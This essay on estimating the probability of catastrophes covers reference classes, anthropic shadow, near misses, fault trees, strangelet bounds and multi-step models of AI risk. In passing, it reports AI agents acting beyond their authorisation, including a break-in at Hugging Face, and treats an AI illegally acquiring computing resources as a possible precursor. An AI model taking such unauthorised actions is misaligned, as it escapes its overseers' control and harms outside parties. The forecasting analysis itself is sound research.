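A commenter on the essay imagined intelligent aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit. If they saw one the size of the Moon heading towards them, the commenter suggested, they would hardly call the probability of extinction unknowable. The author agreed, because the aliens could learn how gravity and collisions work from other events, but said that people disagree about the mechanism itself in the case of AI.

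The commenter thought ordinary evidence would settle that disagreement too. People who argue about AI catastrophe make claims about algorithms, economics and politics, and others challenge those claims with further facts. An ideal reasoner with unlimited patience could follow all these arguments to the end. It could even simulate, atom by atom, a million civilisations building superintelligent AI.

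The author replied that even a large amount of evidence can't help choose between the two models if both predict all of it. Unlimited computing power would let the reasoner calculate its prior more exactly, but would not supply the missing data. Even with a perfect simulation, someone would still have to decide whether the final arrangement of atoms counted as a catastrophe.

The reply is correct about models that make identical predictions, but it doesn't show that the actual competing models do. It also understates what calculation alone could reveal. Whether a particular training method tends to produce deceptive systems depends largely on the method and the data. Human researchers have to run experiments to find out, but an ideal reasoner could work out the answer by examining both directly. It would still be unsure about methods nobody has invented and decisions nobody has made, so it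 might not reach a single figure, but it could probably rule out many that people now defend.

This argument better describes human forecasters, who can't do these calculations. Two models may fit everything they know equally well, even if the models' predictions would differ if anyone could work them out.

### Agreeing in advance on what would count

As a way out, the author suggests that rivals look for a precursor, an observable event that they all agree must come before the catastrophe, and agree beforehand on whether it would raise or lower their estimates. One of the author's examples is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing resources on its own. For a new pandemic, the precursor could be sustained transmission between humans. Hickman likewise thinks much of the value of forecasting catastrophes lies in identifying their precursors.

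Suppose that a high-risk model gives a precursor a 90% probability of appearing by 2030 and a low-risk model gives it 5%. If the precursor appears, the odds in favour of the high-risk model rise by a factor of 18. If two independent precursors appear, the factor is 324, and someone who gave the high-risk model a credence of 0.1% should raise it to about 24%. If neither appears, someone who began at 20% should fall to about 0.3%. Proponents of each model have to state their probabilities before 2030, or they can explain the result away afterwards, as people could with the break-in at Hugging Face.

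A necessary precursor to a catastrophe is useful even before anyone knows whether it will happen. If rival forecasters agree that the precursor has only a 2% probability of happening by 2030, none of them can consistently give the catastrophe more than 2% by that date.

Precursors that everyone considers necessary may be hard to find. The theft in the author's example isn't necessary, because an AI system could rent its computing resources legally, or people could deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe. A broader precursor, such as "AI systems gain access to large amounts of computing power", would cover more routes, but it would also occur in many worlds where nothing goes wrong, so observing it would do little to distinguish between the models. Some precursors might also appear only days before the catastrophe, too late for agreement to be useful.

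## What can be inferred from past events

At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in the 77 years to 2026 no nuclear-armed state used them against another. The observed frequency of such exchanges is zero, but their probability is presumably higher, just as a coin that has landed tails ten times in a row may still land heads. Sceptics are right that nobody can derive a single figure from such a record without further assumptions, but the assumptions needed here are simple enough to inspect.

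### When an event has never happened

Laplace's bet on the sunrise came from a rule that people still use. It starts by treating every annual probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A run of n quiet years has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ, which is tiny if p is large, so the run counts heavily against high values of p. Averaging over all the values, weighted by how well each fits the run, gives the probability of the event in the next year:

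1/(n + 2)

After 77 years without an event, this is 1/79, or about 1.3%. A version named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys starts with more weight on probabilities close to 0 and 1. Its formula for n years without an event is 0.5/(n + 1), which gives about 0.6% after 77 years.

A third method needs no prior. It finds the annual probability p at which 77 years without the event would have had only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of years, gives p as roughly 3/n, or 3.9%. This upper bound doesn't by itself justify being 95% sure that the true figure is lower, because someone with strong independent reasons to expect 5% a year might conclude that the world has been lucky.

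The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates differ by a factor of two, and more years without an event would not remove the difference. After 1,000 such years, the estimates would be about 0.1% and 0.05%. The numerator in each formula works like a count of imaginary events that the forecaster adds to the record before looking at it, one for Laplace and half of one for Jeffreys. Since the real record contains no events, only the imaginary ones keep the estimate above zero. A forecaster who added a hundredth of an event would get about 0.01%, and no one could use the 77-year record to show that she was wrong. A record without events is therefore much better evidence against high estimates than against low ones.

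The formulas also treat all years alike, so 1962 counts the same as 1996, although Ord put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at 10 to 50%. Suppose the danger arises only in serious crises, and there have been five (an invented number). Laplace's rule then gives a 1/7, or 14%, chance of nuclear war in the next crisis. If crises keep coming about once every 15 years, the average risk is still about 1% a year, but an official who relies on that average during a crisis will underestimate the danger by a factor of about 14.

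The estimate also depends on the unit of time. If each year is a trial, Laplace's rule puts the probability of an exchange in the next 77 years at about 50%. If the whole period is one trial without an exchange, the probability is 1/3. If the event is any use of nuclear weapons in war, 1945 counts, and applying the rule to one event in 82 years gives a probability of 2.4% for the next year. None of these figures is the probability of a catastrophe, because an exchange might stop after a few weapons.

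### From small events to large ones

When a record contains no large events, smaller ones may show how often to expect large ones. This works well for asteroids. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) notes that geologists can date impact craters and compare their sizes. The same physics applies to a rock 100 metres across and one 10 kilometres across, and an impact doesn't change how later asteroids behave. Astronomers can also check the estimate by counting asteroids.

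Wars are harder. Researchers often describe their sizes with a power law, under which the probability that a war with at least m deaths reaches x deaths is

(x/m)^(−a)

The exponent a determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. For a war that has killed 1,000 people, the probability of reaching 8 billion deaths is about 1 in 2,800 if a is 0.5, 1 in 68,000 if it is 0.7, and 1 in 8 million if it is 1. If a researcher estimates a as 0.7 from 100 wars, the usual margin of error is about 0.56 to 0.84, which gives probabilities from about 1 in 7,000 to 1 in 600,000. That range is valid only if the same law holds for wars far larger than any on record.

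A few extreme cases also dominate the average. If one war in 1,000 kills a billion people and every other war kills 100,000, the true average is about 1.1 million deaths. But a record of 100 wars has a 90% chance of containing none of the huge ones, and its average will then be 100,000. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tried to correct for this in data on 2,000 years of wars. The true average is finite because a war cannot kill more people than exist, and they estimated it from the shape of the tail of the distribution. Their estimate was considerably higher than the average of the recorded wars.

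Researchers also disagree about whether the record since 1945 reflects a safer world. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) modelled wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that an unchanging process could plausibly produce both the violence of the two world wars and the relative quiet that followed. The quiet would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to count as a statistically significant trend. Nuclear deterrence or trade may still have made war less likely, because a test this weak could miss a real improvement. But Clauset's result means that the quiet itself is poor evidence of one.

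Industrial accidents raise the same difficulty, since one Chernobyl or Bhopal can outweigh decades of smaller failures. Better statistics also can't show whether an accident or war could kill everyone. Such an event would have to reach people on remote islands and overcome every attempt to contain it, and a curve fitted to smaller events contains no information about whether anything could do that.

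### Reference classes for advanced AI

For AI, the choice of past cases matters even more. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas. The prior probability that it causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets these classes. He presents the work as rough and invites readers to change the weights. The table gives his averages for a fifty-year period.

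| Reference class | What he estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of human extinction, given none so far | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

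Much of the range comes from the method of averaging. Over all the classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of 0.032%. With estimates of 10% and 0.001%, for example, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, because it depends almost entirely on the higher figure. The geometric mean is about 0.1%, because it gives equal weight to each factor of ten. Freitas-Groff calculates the geometric mean using odds. A single zero would make the result zero, so he first replaces zeros with the next lowest value. This replacement is why the geometric mean for AI systems is higher than the arithmetic mean.

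The arithmetic mean seems better suited to this problem because the classes represent different views of what AI resembles. The geometric mean might cancel some of the noise if the classes were noisy measurements of the same quantity. Someone who gives a 10% credence to the view that AI resembles the arrival of humans should include a tenth of the risk that view implies in their estimate, however low the risk is under the other views. The drawback is that the answer then depends heavily on the weight of the most alarming class.

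Humans belong to that class, and about half of the species of megafauna, large animals such as mammoths, died out after people arrived. Freitas-Groff worries that humans are an unusual case, since he knows of no other ape that has caused such extinctions. If he divides the 50% figure by the eight species of great ape, it falls to 6.25%, and if he divides it by 450 species of primate, it falls to 0.11%. If he counts genera, the groups to which species belong, the figure is 67% for humans, or about 17% when divided by the four genera of great ape.

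The divisions suit different questions. Dividing by 450 is reasonable for estimating how often a fairly clever kind of animal wipes out others. But people worry about AI because it might surpass humans as far as humans surpass other primates, and a typical monkey is weak evidence about that case. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the unusual case is also the most intelligent species. The estimate also depends on assumptions about timing. If AI caused extinctions as slowly as early humans did, almost none would occur in its first fifty years, but if its effects depended on how much computation it had done, all of them could occur within that time. He gives some weight to both assumptions.

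For inventions he uses Jeffreys's formula, with past inventions in place of quiet years. He looked for technologies that someone might reasonably have feared would end humanity. Counting about 80 separate inventions gives a probability of 0.6%, while grouping them into about nine categories gives 5%. Neither count is wrong, but the results differ by a factor of eight. He thinks even the lower figure may be too high, because the formula starts at 50% and doesn't account for humanity's long survival.

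The class of other extinction threats has the opposite weakness, because most of these hazards don't pursue people, whereas an AI system with its own aims might. The class includes asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. A power-law estimate for biological attacks gives a terrorist attack about a 1 in 90,000 chance of killing 8 billion people.

Freitas-Groff concludes that estimates of existential risk in the single digits or low double digits, in percent, fit the reference classes well. Only the megafauna, taken alone, support a much higher probability of extinction. His results for takeover, which he measures as the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control, surprised him more. They range from 5% to 60%, because humans, governments and companies have all taken control of a great deal without driving everyone else to extinction. The extinction figures alone may therefore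 be too low for someone concerned with a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

Many of these estimates count humanity's survival as evidence of safety. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survivors systematically underestimate how often potentially fatal events occur, because no one is left to record the cases in which everyone died. The absence of such cases from our records therefore doesn't show that they are unlikely.

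In the example from *Anthropic Shadow*, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in each period of a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Given that humanity survived a period, the probability that it contained an eruption is

(0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11

Survivors can therefore expect to find eruptions in about one period out of 11, although the true chance is one in two. If they used that frequency to estimate the chance, their estimate would be too low by a factor of 5.5.

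Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. Eruptions that frequent and deadly would probably have left no survivors, so the existence of survivors is strong evidence against a high rate. An example shows how the two arguments differ. Suppose the chance of an eruption per period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and a geologist starts with a credence of 50% in each. She then learns that humanity has lived through 11 periods with exactly one eruption.

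| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 in favour of 1/11 |
| One eruption, given survival | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 in favour of 1/2 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 in favour of 1/11 |

If the geologist takes survival for granted and updates only on the number of eruptions, her credence in the higher rate rises from 50% to 80%. If she uses all her evidence, it falls to about 1.4%. Thomas thinks the claim that survivors underestimate the danger comes from leaving out the first row.

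He supports this with a story about Jacob, who tosses a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. Jacob's dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it stays quiet. Before Jacob counts the heads, the silence suggests there were few. Once he has counted them, the silence is no further evidence about the coin. In the same way, once people know how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal is evidence about how deadly eruptions are, but not about how often they happen. Toby Crisford made a similar argument earlier, in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, about a planet where the colour of the sky takes the place of survival.

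Thomas argues that people on Earth can treat humanity's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare, even though they could not have observed their own extinction. In Thomas's example, a Martian named Jill would have been alive to see humanity die out, so she can clearly use its survival as evidence. Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about the planet's history and differs only in knowing that he is Jack. His being Jack is no more likely under one rate of eruptions than another, so he should reach the same estimate as Jill.

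Survivorship bias does occur when subjects are chosen because they survived. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack. She would have learned a lot if she had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and they had all reached 100. Nobody chose Earth from a list of planets because life on it had survived, so our situation seems closer to the second case, although Thomas warns that neither comparison is exact.

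The argument does depend on how people should reason about their own place in the world. Thomas relies on a version of Lewis's Principal Principle that applies to people who know who and where they are, which he defends in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). Some philosophers instead reason as though each person were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. Readers discussing a forum post by Rose (2024) calculated how much this matters in an example where the annual risk of extinction is either 50% or 10%, with equal credence in each. After one safe year, ordinary updating lowers the credence in the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. With two inhabited planets, the random-draw rule lowers it to 38.5%, so most of the reduction remains even on that view.

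Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used humanity's survival for about 200,000 years to estimate the natural risk of extinction. Survival for that long is about a million times more likely if the annual risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that this record might be uninformative if intelligent observers take that long to develop, and adjusted for this. Thomas replies that the fact that humans survived long enough to become observers is itself part of the evidence, and that including it cancels the adjustment.

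The dispute makes little difference for nuclear weapons. Suppose the chance of a nuclear exchange is 1% a year and, very pessimistically, that each exchange has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Survivors would then underestimate the chance of an exchange by a factor of only 1.11, even under the formula of Ćirković and colleagues. The choice between Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's changes the estimate far more.

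### Near misses

A reactor can run for years without an accident and still come close to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies such cases in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Its analysts enter a real failure into a model of the plant and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage. They call an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel at one spot in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only the thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The analysts put the probability of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

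Near misses can give a much better estimate of accident probability than a record of zero accidents alone. Suppose a group of reactors has run for a combined 1,000 years without core damage but has had 20 near misses, each with a 1 in 1,000 probability of causing it (invented figures). The probabilities add up to 0.02 expected accidents in 1,000 years, or 1 in 50,000 per reactor-year. Laplace's rule, which uses only the absence of accidents, gives about 1 in 1,000.

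The lower figure is credible only if the analysts know most of the ways a core can be damaged, know which safety systems were still working, and hear about failures that did no harm. The total omits any route to disaster that nobody has thought of, so it may be too low.

In 2026, AI developers reported cases, including the break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) did things that people had not authorised. These cases look like precursors of catastrophe, and they show that capable agents sometimes exceed their instructions in ways that affect outsiders. They also favour theories that predicted them over theories that implied they were unlikely, but it is much harder to estimate the probability of catastrophe from them.

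The first difficulty is working out how often incidents occur. Regulators know how many years each reactor has run, but a list of AI incidents doesn't show how many times agents ran without one. Ten reported cases in a thousand comparable runs would imply a much higher rate than ten in a billion. Developers may also find more cases because they look harder, or because they test agents under conditions designed to provoke misbehaviour. The systems change within months, so last year's rate may not apply to this year's agents.

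A larger difficulty is estimating how likely an incident is to lead to catastrophe. At Davis-Besse, the analysts could list what else had to fail. An AI agent that breaks into a company's computers might be many steps from killing a large share of humanity, and researchers disagree about what those steps are and whether people would stop it. Suppose two forecasters agree that there will be ten such incidents next year, but one gives each incident a one in a billion chance of leading to catastrophe and the other gives it one in 10,000. Their estimates of the total risk from these incidents are then 1 in 100 million and 1 in 1,000. Better counts of incidents would not narrow this gap, because the forecasters already agree on the number.

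Freitas-Groff used a more direct method on an earlier set of AI incidents, going back to 1982. He fitted several statistical distributions to the number of people harmed and extrapolated them to 8 billion deaths. He did this for critical incidents, which killed or nearly killed many people or caused disruption on a national scale. Under a normal distribution, the chance that such an incident would cause 8 billion deaths was effectively zero. Under a Pareto distribution, which follows a power law, it was as high as 1.3 in 100,000. None of the distributions passed a test of fit to the data. At most a few dozen of the incidents had killed anyone, and he regards the extrapolation as uninformative about extinction.

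The 2026 cases would be more useful if developers recorded how many comparable runs stayed within their limits and what stopped each run that exceeded them. An agent that stopped only because it ran out of time is a much closer miss than one that a safeguard caught at its first attempt. Forecasters could also agree in advance which kinds of incident would change their estimates.

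## What can be calculated from models of how a catastrophe happens

The analysts who studied Davis-Besse could estimate how likely the corroded lid was to lead to an accident because they had a model of everything else that would have had to fail. Engineers use the same kind of model for accidents that have never come close to happening. They break the accident into smaller failures that are common enough to count, such as a pump that doesn't start, and calculate how often enough of these would happen together to cause the accident.

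### Fault trees

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was an early and influential attempt to calculate the probability of a reactor accident from a model. About 50 commercial reactors were running in the United States at the time, and none had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years, so his team could not estimate the probability by counting accidents. Rasmussen thought that faster computers and more operating data would let him add up the probabilities of a huge number of chains of failures instead (Nuclear News, 2021).

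The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a system to its possible causes. Beard and colleagues describe two ways to combine these causes. At an "and" gate, the system fails only if all the causes occur, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities. At an "or" gate, any one cause is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate enough when they are small.

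In a small invented example, a reactor has a serious leak once in 1,000 years. Either of two emergency pumps can cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. The operators switch the pumps off by mistake 1 time in 10,000.

- Both pumps fail: 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000
- Cooling fails: 1/10,000 + 1/10,000 = 1/5,000
- The core melts: 1/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 1 in 5 million per year

Nobody has to wait 5 million years for this figure, because people can test pumps every month.

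Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures are caused by a failure of the power supply they share. Each pump still fails on 1 in 100 occasions, so testing the pumps one at a time gives the same result as before. But on 1 in 1,000 occasions the supply fails and stops both. The probability that both pumps fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 925, and the probability of a melted core rises to about 1 in 850,000 per year. A third pump on the same supply would hardly help, because all three would still fail together on about 1 in 1,000 occasions, rather than the 1 in a million found by multiplying their failure rates.

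An analyst who knows about the supply can add it to the tree as a separate cause, but shared causes that nobody has noticed remain a problem. Beard and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks, the belief networks in Kinney's argument, because they handle dependence between parts much better than fault trees. But the modeller has to provide a probability for every dependence.

### How the reactor and Shuttle figures fared

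Rasmussen's team put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors expected by 1980. It put the probability of an accident killing 1,000 or more people soon afterwards at 1 in a million per year for all 100 reactors combined, about the same as the probability of a meteorite killing that many. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

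The engineers had data on how often pumps, pipes and valves fail, but they had to judge which chains of failures to include. They admitted they could not prove they had found them all, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total significantly.

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the commission asked Harold Lewis, a physicist, to lead a review. Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, writes in the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that the reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to a summary whose "soothing tones" hid the uncertainty. On television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said that his group had no reason to think the risk was either overstated or understated, and was sure only that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated how uncertain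 its conclusions were.

In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary but still supported wider use of the method (NRC, 1979). Two months later a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as significant contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident.

The later record casts more doubt on the study's estimated rate than on its list of causes, though this depends on which reactors one counts. The United States has run about 100 reactors for about four decades, or 4,000 reactor-years, with one core melt. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt was about 18%, so this record doesn't refute the study, but it fits the top of the team's range, 1 in 4,000, better. Worldwide, eight accidents have damaged a core in a little over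 15,000 reactor-years, or about one in 1,900. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, the probability of eight or more would have been about 1 in 800,000. The worldwide count includes designs the team didn't study, such as the reactor at Chernobyl, so it mainly shows that nobody should have applied the American figure to the world's reactors.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in a report for the commission, discuss why such models are still needed now that real accidents, including the one at Fukushima, provide data. One good reason is that a plant's owner can use a fault tree, but not a count of eight accidents, to decide whether to buy a third pump or a second power supply, even if the fault tree's total is wrong by a factor of ten.

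The Space Shuttle is a clearer case of a wrong estimate. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. He pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the time the programme ended in 2011, the Shuttles had made 135 flights and two had been destroyed. The probability of losing at least two in that many flights is about 39% using the engineers' figure and less than one in a million using the managers'.

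### Compton's three in a million

Physicists at Los Alamos had to consider whether an atomic bomb could start a nuclear reaction in the air that would spread through the whole atmosphere. This disaster had no parts they could test. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller analyzed the problem and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect such a disaster.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, traces the figure of three in a million, later associated with the episode, to an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been higher than that figure, and that calculation had put the chance slightly lower.

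Kent could find no basis for such a figure in the analysis. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had been central to the work. Bethe thought that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". He considered the analysis definitive, because no plausible explosion could reach the conditions for a runaway reaction, and therefore thought it gave no basis for any probability.

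Konopinski and his co-authors were a little less sure. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had allowed for, and they wanted further work because their argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Anyone estimating the probability of catastrophe at the time would have had to rely mainly on these doubts, which the physicists hadn't quantified.

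### What the Moon's survival rules out

In 1999 public concern turned to a new collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, built to smash gold nuclei together. The most worrying idea was that the collisions might create a "strangelet", a lump of a hypothetical dense form of matter. If strangelets were stable enough and negatively charged, one could absorb ordinary nuclei, grow and eventually consume the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think such objects don't exist. Two groups also looked for evidence that didn't rely on theory alone.

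Busza and colleagues, who reviewed the risk for the laboratory, used the Moon. Cosmic rays have struck it for 4.5 billion years, and some of the collisions resemble those in the collider. If these could produce dangerous strangelets, one might have destroyed the Moon by now. On the most cautious assumptions in the revised version of their review, the Moon has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 ten-year runs of the collider. If a run has a small probability p of causing a disaster, the Moon should have met about 100,000p dangerous strangelets, and the probability that it met none is

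e^(−100,000p)

| Risk of disaster in a ten-year run | Dangerous strangelets expected on the Moon | Probability that the Moon survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 3 in 100,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Kent takes from the review a bound of 1 in 100,000, the risk at which one dangerous strangelet would be expected. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk that high. Rejecting only risks that give the Moon less than a 5% chance of surviving raises the bound to 3 in 100,000, by the same reasoning that gave 3/n for n quiet years.

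The Moon's survival gives only an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate, because any lower risk also fits the evidence. It is compatible with a risk of 1 in a million, 1 in a trillion or zero, and if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. The bound also depends on how much evidence there is. If the Moon were half as old, the bound would be twice as high, although the collider would be no more dangerous.

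Although the Moon's age is measured, the bound also depends on theories about strangelets, which nobody has seen. Busza and colleagues obtained bounds of 2 in a million and 2 in 100 billion from less cautious assumptions about how strangelets form. The Moon might be a poor substitute for the collider, because a strangelet created by a cosmic ray would move fast through lunar rock and might break up where a slower one from a collider would survive.

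Experts have misread these bounds. In the first version of their review, Busza and colleagues said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", and they removed the remark after Kent criticised it. Kent suspects that they had reasoned from the case in which disaster is nearly certain. If the collider were almost sure to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have met at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets and would almost certainly not have survived. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, but not a risk of 1 in 10,000.

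The other group, Dar and colleagues, used the rate at which astronomers see stars explode. They got a bound of 2 in 100 million for a ten-year run and said the collider would be safe for 500 million years. But over the 50 million runs in that period, a bound of 2 in 100 million per run adds up to 1, so it does not rule out the Earth's destruction. Kent thinks an acceptable risk must be far lower than most of these bounds.

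He accepts that theory and observation together might be reassuring where neither would be enough alone. But the two aren't independent, because if the theory of strangelets is wrong, the calculation about the Moon may be wrong too.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose a report on some new experiment concludes that the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that readers shouldn't adopt that figure as their own. It is the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the report can't include the possibility that its own argument is flawed. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, then

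P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. In their example, the argument looks solid, and a reader puts the probability of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. She also thinks that, even with a flaw, a catastrophe would have a probability of only 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred. If the report had called the catastrophe impossible, replacing one in a billion with zero would barely change the total.

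Ord and colleagues agree with the objection that, in general, a flaw in the argument makes the answer more uncertain but not necessarily higher. When the reported probability is one in a billion, however, almost any other figure would be higher, so doubt about the argument raises the total. Doubt would likewise lower a figure very close to 100%. It makes little difference to moderate figures. With the reader's two inputs, a reported 10% becomes 9.99%.

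Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of research could bring the probability back down. They reply that a second, independent argument would help, because the second term would then apply only if both were flawed. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example falls to one in a billion. The remaining doubt can be small enough to accept, given what is at stake. But the arguments must again be independent. If they share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the second term can't fall below about one in 10 million.

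The probability that an analysis is flawed can be roughly estimated from error rates in other fields. Journals retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the medical papers in one large database, and a statistical model suggested that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat retraction rates as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws and regard their own estimate of 1 in 1,000 as optimistic. They also suggest looking separately for errors in the theory, in the model that applies it and in the calculation. Studies of hospitals found a wrong dose in about 1 to 2% of drug administrations, even though patients' lives depended on the arithmetic. Risk analysts are probably more careful, so Ord and colleagues suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple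 calculation. An analysis with 20 such calculations would then have about a 2% chance of containing an error, although many errors wouldn't matter.

Nobody has comparable data for the other input, the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Setting it at one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000 gives a total of about 2 in a billion, while setting it at 1 in 10 gives 1 in 10,000. The formula is a strong reason to distrust a reported probability of one in a billion, but replacing that figure requires a judgement about how likely a catastrophe is if the experts have made a mistake.

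### Multiplying the steps to an AI catastrophe

People make similar calculations for AI, but without components they can test. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report divides the route to a catastrophe into six steps and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying his own estimates gave about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%.

Alex Bates adapted the steps in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* into questions for 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates asked them about the danger of losing control of artificial general intelligence, assuming that someone builds it.

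| Step, if the earlier ones hold | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use such systems | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems (whose aims suit people) are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 57.0% |
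| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six | 18.7% |

When Bates asked for the overall probability directly, the average answer was 23.2%, so the respondents were fairly consistent. But every input is a judgement, so the survey measures only what the respondents believed.

Bates's main point is that the averages hide how much the answers vary. Bates's simulation picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied them, and repeated the process 5,000 times. The product was below 3% in about half of the runs and 50% or more in about 5%. One low answer keeps the product low because no other answer can exceed 100% to offset it. If four steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the product is about 1%, and a final step at 100% leaves it unchanged. Bates's headline figure is the geometric mean of the runs, about 1.6%.

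A credence in a catastrophe should be an ordinary weighted average, as with the ideal reasoner who might say either 1% or 46%, so 1.6% is not a good one. When the computer picks each answer independently, the average of the products must be close to the product of the averages, which is 18.7%. Bates accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% gives fair betting odds, and cares more about the whole distribution. Unlike the 18.7% average, the distribution can show that the risk is probably below 3% but might be above 50%. In that case it is worth spending a lot to find out which, and Bates recommends research on that question.

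The random picks create a further difficulty, because they combine answers from people who may disagree at every step. Suppose half of the respondents say 90% for each of two steps and the other half say 10% for each. Picking an answer independently for each step gives four equally likely products, 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%, which average 25%, although no respondent's own answers imply 9%. The respondents' own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. The geometric mean is 9% either way. So a distribution made from mixed answers may not match any respondent's view or the uncertainty a well-informed person should have.

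### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen and his co-authors Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start instead from four ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In a cultural plateau, people ban the research. With alignment, powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity. With oversight, people can reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy it. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so they multiply the probabilities of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier ways have failed. The table gives five imagined people's estimates of the chance that each way succeeds.

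| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
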